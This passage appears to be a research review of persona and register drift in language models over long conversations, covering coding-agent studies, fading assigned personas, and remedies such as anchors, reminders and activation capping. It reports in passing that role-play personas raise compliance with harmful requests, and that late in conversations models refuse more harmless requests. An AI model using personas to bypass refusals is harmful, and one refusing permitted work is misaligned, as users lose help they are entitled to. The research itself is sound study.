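
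Prediction alone doesn't explain why models converge more than people, because a perfect predictor of human conversation would converge only as much as people do. Some of the excess may come from the low temperature the team used to generate replies. A low temperature makes a model choose its most probable words more often, and these often include words that have just appeared in the conversation.

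A second explanation is that people prefer replies that sound like their own writing, so training on human ratings rewards matching. *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark for how likeable a model is to a particular user, gives its top mark for formality to replies that feel like a natural continuation of the user's tone, and marks down a "corporate voice". But this shows what the benchmark's designers value, not what raters rewarded during training. If this explanation were right, post-training should increase convergence, but in the tests by Blevins and colleagues it reduced convergence on most measures.

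Ratings could still encourage some kinds of matching. A reply that repeats a name the user mentioned, or acknowledges the user's distress, may seem attentive even if its grammar stays close to the default register. This would fit the result for proper nouns and the emotional matching in companion chatbots, but none of these studies tests it.

The third explanation is product design. Kagami and, if xAI's account is correct, Grok matched their users because their prompts included instructions to do so. The cause of companion apps' emotional replies is harder to determine from outside. It could be a hidden prompt, training that rewards long conversations, or a language model's usual response to emotional text.

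An experimenter could compare the three explanations by writing 100 questions in both a formal and a slangy version. Both versions would go to a base model, the model after training on sample dialogues, the model after training on human ratings, and the finished product with its system prompt. A judge would rate the formality of each reply without seeing the question. If the base model's replies to the two versions already differ widely in formality, prediction is the likely cause. If the gap widens after training on ratings, approval contributes. If it widens only in the finished product, the cause is probably the prompt. Usually only the developer can run the full comparison, because outsiders rarely have access to the intermediate models.

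## How long a shift lasts and what restores the default register

Researchers use the term "persona drift" for two opposite movements. A model that starts a conversation as the default Assistant may move away from that persona, and a model told by its system prompt to speak as a pirate may gradually return to it. Someone trying to restore the professional register would want to prevent the first kind of drift and encourage the second.

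The two are compatible, because drift is movement away from a starting point. Post-training sets that point in one case, and a few lines of system prompt set it in the other. As the conversation grows, it may make another manner of speaking more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pirate prompt starts the log odds of "pirate" over "Assistant" at 3, and each round of office work lowers them by 0.1. After 30 rounds they reach zero, where the two are equally likely. If the log odds of "frank colleague" over "Assistant who disclaims all preferences" start at −2 and each round raises them by 0.1, they reach zero after 20 rounds. In a single conversation, the pirate could then fade while the model begins to name its favourite programming language.

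A researcher could test this by running one long work session twice, with and without the pirate prompt. If the conversation is changing the model's style, the replies in the two versions should grow more alike, and both should end up different from the model's replies in a new chat.

### Away from the default

Ding and colleagues collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, models that read files, run commands and edit code. The sessions came from 29 donors, and each had between 28 and 2,484 user messages. Nine sessions were not software work, and most of those were research or manuscript writing.

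To take a measurement, the team copied a session up to a chosen point, added a short aside and one of 25 questions, and threw the copy away after the model had replied. The session itself never contained the question, so an early measurement couldn't affect a later one. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The tested model also answered the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns. The drift gap is then

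drift gap = average over the questions of (score after filler − score after the real session)

A positive gap means the real session moved the replies further from the Assistant's register than an equally long stretch of nonsense did.

For the main comparison, the team tested 23 models at 12 places in one session of 1,242 user messages. They used the five questions closest to the work, such as what kind of code the model finds most beautiful. Seventeen models shifted by at least 0.30 points. The table shows a selection of the results.

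| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Opus 4.1 have almost the same gap for different reasons. Llama kept the assistant register throughout, while Opus 4.1 scored below 1 even after filler, so its score had little room to fall. That low starting score may explain much of its near-zero gap, which Ding and colleagues treat as a puzzle. Opus 4.1 still changed on the scripted test that asks for a single command, where it complied 17.5 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler and its replies were typically seven to ten times as long.

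Every model in the comparison read a transcript in which a Claude model had written the assistant's turns. Since earlier replies act as examples, the gap for a GPT or Llama model may partly measure how readily it imitates Claude. Nobody has yet tested all 23 models on sessions in which each model wrote its own earlier replies.

The shift affected manner and preferences much more than identity. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", 0.42 for questions about preferences, and only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" Questions with a factual answer, such as the capital of France, showed no gap in 21 of 22 models. This is some evidence that the judge is reliable, although a one-word answer can show little difference in register.

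### Early, and stable afterwards

The team checked four Claude models at eight points in roughly the first 1,500 messages of the main session and found that much of the shift away from the default register appeared early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single message, which can hardly be the effect of a long session. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 after five messages, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 after 25. The gaps later fluctuated and sometimes grew.

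Ding and colleagues' result appears to conflict with that of Lu and colleagues, whose coding conversations of up to 15 turns stayed near the default. Length alone can't explain the difference if the shift takes 25 messages or fewer. However, Lu and colleagues read the model's activations while it helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model's tastes. A model's activations may well stay close to the Assistant while it explains a bug, even if it would answer a personal question more freely than in a new chat.

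The shift also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Across 169 compactions in the larger collection, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to +0.02). Claude Sonnet 5, the model in this analysis, had an average gap of about 0.17, so a complete reset would have reduced it much more.

One reason may be that the shift doesn't depend on the particular history. A shuffled session, or somebody else's, had nearly the same effect as the real one. A summary of coding work followed by more coding work is still the same kind of text. In the main session, the team also measured 100 messages after each compaction, so a brief reset could have disappeared by then.

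### What the judges disagree about

The measured size of the shift depends on which model judges it. In the main session, a GPT-5 judge and the Claude judge broadly agreed, both giving an average gap of 0.32 at a late point across 19 models. In the larger collection, which tested Sonnet 5, judges from five model families gave average gaps from −0.12 to +0.17. The GPT and Claude judges gave the two extremes, so they disagreed even about the direction of the shift. Combining all five judges gives +0.04, about 1% of the scale. Combining only the GPT and Claude judges gives +0.025, which the team can't distinguish from zero.

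For Sonnet 5, the evidence doesn't establish that real coding sessions shift the register. The same evidence also weakens the compaction result, which depends on the Claude judge and on Sonnet 5. The comparison between models is better supported. All five judge families ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and the open model Qwen3-32B, which a different judge scored, had a positive gap in all 57 sessions.

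In September 2026, the team added three newer models. Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 only 0.01. Only the Claude judge scored these replies. Judges differed by 0.28 points on Sonnet 5, and a disagreement of that size would still leave Opus 5 with a large shift but could reverse the sign of the other two gaps. Newer models are evidently not all steadier than older ones, and knowing who made a model helps little in predicting how far it will shift.

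### Assigned personas fade

Researchers have studied the movement back towards the default for longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts and let them talk for eight rounds. One prompt might require the model to reply in French, and another to express great joy. The team then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and used a short program to score whether the reply still followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, the copies gradually stopped following their own prompts and began to follow their partner's, which they could only infer from what the partner wrote.

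Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism. Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens, and the share that goes to the system prompt is

π(t) = sum of the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens at step t

In the head the team plotted, from the smaller LLaMA2-7B, this share stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply between turns. If the growing text were simply diluting the share, it would have fallen within replies too. The team's explanation is that a model's own tokens stay within a narrow range of directions set by the prompt, while the other speaker's tokens can widen that range. The team proved this only for a much simplified model.

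The team acknowledged that its data show only a correlation between fading attention to the system prompt and fading personas. Based on this correlation, it proposed a remedy called split-softmax, which increases attention to the system prompt while the model writes. The team reported that split-softmax balanced keeping the persona and general performance better than two alternatives, one of which was repeating the prompt. But split-softmax requires control over the model's internals.

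The models in that study are now old. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer ones, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. System prompts assigned each model one of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat. In half of the conversations, an interviewer asked the character about itself, and in the other half, users asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon.

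The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user brought tasks. The models' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known traits and towards the scores of the same model with no persona. The models also used the persona's characteristic words less often and phrases such as "As an AI" more often. A full context window was not the cause, since even the longest conversations filled less than three quarters of it.

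These results show that the models were moving back toward the default register, which a falling persona score alone could not show. The return was incomplete, though. After 100 rounds, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character from the default had fallen by only 41%. Larger models lost less of the character than smaller ones. Very few users will reach this point, because the conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats.

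Refusals changed along with style. At first, the characters complied with harmful requests more often than the default Assistant did, but this difference shrank as the conversation went on. In the interviews, the models also began to refuse more harmless requests. One character who had earlier described how to stage a massacre for a television show refused to do so after 102 rounds.

The interviews conflict with the idea that context alone pulls the persona away. They contained dozens of replies in character, which should have reinforced the persona as examples, but it still faded, only more slowly. Perhaps the system prompt loses influence faster than the examples gain it, or small lapses in early replies act as examples of the default. Replacing every earlier reply with one perfectly in character would help distinguish these explanations, because if the persona still faded, lapses could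 not be the cause.

### A short exchange and its placebo

Ding and colleagues tried to undo the shift in coding sessions by inserting an "anchor" of two scripted exchanges, about 78 tokens in total, between the session and the question. In one, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the assistant acknowledges this. In the other, the user asks for single-line commands with no introduction. In the example given, the response to "list files in the current directory" should be only "ls".

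The anchor brought nearly all the models close to the top score. To find out why, the team compared it with other insertions in ten sessions with Sonnet 5. Three of the other insertions were placebos that had the same structure as the anchor but didn't mention a persona.

| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| The written instructions twice, with no sample | 2.99 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Placebo: short numbered lists | 2.16 |
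| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

An exchange about converting kilometres to metres raised the score by 0.46, a third of the anchor's effect. The rest depended on the anchor's content. But the anchor includes the claim that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the judge gives higher scores to replies that repeat it. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the model has returned to its own default. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 2.77 with the anchor, so the anchor made its register more guarded than it had been without any coding session.

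The placebo repaired format almost as well as the anchor. In 20 sessions, the team asked Sonnet 5 for output in four strict formats that neither the anchor nor the placebo had demonstrated, such as a table with an exact header. Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of the tests with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the placebo (unit conversions). In nearly all the failures, the output was correct but inside an unwanted code block.

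An exchange about kilometres restored the format as well as a reminder about being an AI assistant did, so the reminder's content was probably not what repaired it. Both exchanges were recent and paired a brief request with a bare answer. This suggests that any fresh example of disciplined answering helps, whether or not it mentions the persona.

The model may still be copying the latest example rather than resetting to its default. An experimenter could test this by inserting an equally short exchange with a rambling answer. That exchange should also improve the format if the interruption itself returns the model to its default, but make it worse if the model is copying.

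Some repairs also lasted longer than others. The anchor's advantage over no insertion for format fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterward to 3.3 points about 100 messages later. Its advantage over the unit conversions for register had not shrunk by then, but a reminder of the session's original goal lost most of its effect.

Repeating the written instructions worked at least as well as the anchor on the questions about the model itself. It added about 160 tokens, which is very little in a long session. The comparison slightly favours repetition because the second copy always came directly before the question. Position also mattered in another test, where the anchor in a recent user turn scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher in four Claude models than its identity reminder did in the system prompt.

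If the user in the running example wants formal answers again, the easiest remedy is to ask for them in the latest message and include one formal sample, which takes about ten seconds. This is an extrapolation, because Ding and colleagues tested guarded answers and strict formats rather than formality.

### When to remind, and of what

A developer who wants a character to last can repeat the reminder on a schedule, or use software to detect when the character slips and intervene. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns. After every fourth turn, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54.

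Scheduled reminders came after turns 8, 16 and 24. Triggered reminders came when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its value at turn 4. Each reminder was either the full persona description or two sentences telling the model to remember it. In a further condition, another model identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a specific correction. The last column shows how much more slowly the score fell from turn 8 onwards than without a reminder.

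| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Full description, scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Two sentences, scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The row without reminders shows that assigned personas still fade quickly in recent models. It doesn't show that the models return to the default Assistant, because the study had no comparison without a persona, and there may also be fewer occasions to show symptoms later in a conversation.

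Reminding the model only when its character slipped had no clear advantage over reminding it on a schedule. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, since the triggered conditions typically used three to five and the schedule used three. A schedule can also act before the score moves, which a trigger can't do. Monitoring takes far more work too, because four judges have to read every stretch of conversation.

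The specific correction did best, but the 87% figure overstates its effect because much of the decline came before the first correction. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points instead of 19.9, a reduction of about 61%. The model that wrote the corrections also saw the scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges would rate next, so its corrections could have raised those scores without restoring the character to the same degree. A separate measure of the character would be a fairer test.

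Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after one reply, which may explain why the effects were so brief. On the schedule with three full descriptions, the score rose by 0.8 points on average across intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 across intervals without one. The second figure includes the steep early decline, so it exaggerates the contrast. The anchor in the coding sessions stayed in the context and still affected register 100 messages later. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that leaving a reminder in place makes its effect last, but a developer could easily try it.

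### Intervening inside the model

A developer with access to the model's activations can limit drift without adding any text. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis to keep the model from moving too far towards role-play. At each chosen layer, the program replaces the activation h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If h · v is already above τ, the min term is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the term is −2, so the program adds 2v and brings the activation back up to 5. Ordinary steering would push every reply, including those that were already close to the default.

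The team set τ near the average position of default replies and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. It then tried 1,100 prompts that assign a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the cap works. None of the four tests measures how well the model plays a character the user requests, the ability a cap seems most likely to damage.

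It is also unclear whether capping would restore the register. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B along the same axis after a coding session. Its activations moved back towards the Assistant, but the judge's scores for its replies fell slightly. This result doesn't rule capping out, because they steered only one layer, and Lu and colleagues found that capping needs several layers at once to be useful. It does show that an internal measurement can return to normal without the replies doing so.

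Training is another option, but it takes more resources. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) trained small additional components for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so that each would keep to the background and opinions of a real survey respondent. Average accuracy in predicting the respondents' answers rose from 27–29% to 38–41%, but the models still got most answers wrong. The questions tested opinions rather than register.

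### Starting afresh

A new chat removes the examples, the frame and the earlier replies together, so it should work better than any reminder, provided the application doesn't carry text over from the old conversation. No study here tests it directly as a remedy. The closest evidence is from Ding and colleagues, who compared Sonnet 5's replies after a real session with its replies after no earlier conversation. The difference was 0.68 points, against 0.20 when they compared the real session with nonsense filler text. Even long filler seems to loosen the register, and an empty context avoids that too. The scores come from the Claude judge, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

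A user who starts a new conversation loses the work in the old one. In another experiment, the same team had Sonnet 4.6 continue a coding task after either its real session or an equally long session on something else. With the real session, it filled in the details of its next command more accurately, by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the earlier work belonged to the same task but by only 0.02 when it didn't. The direction of this result is expected, since a model can't use a file name it hasn't read, but there were only seven usable cases of the same task and ten of a different one.

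A user can keep part of that benefit by copying the necessary facts into the new chat without the old replies. The facts should be in plain notes, because a summary that preserves the tone of the old conversation could shift the new chat into the same register.
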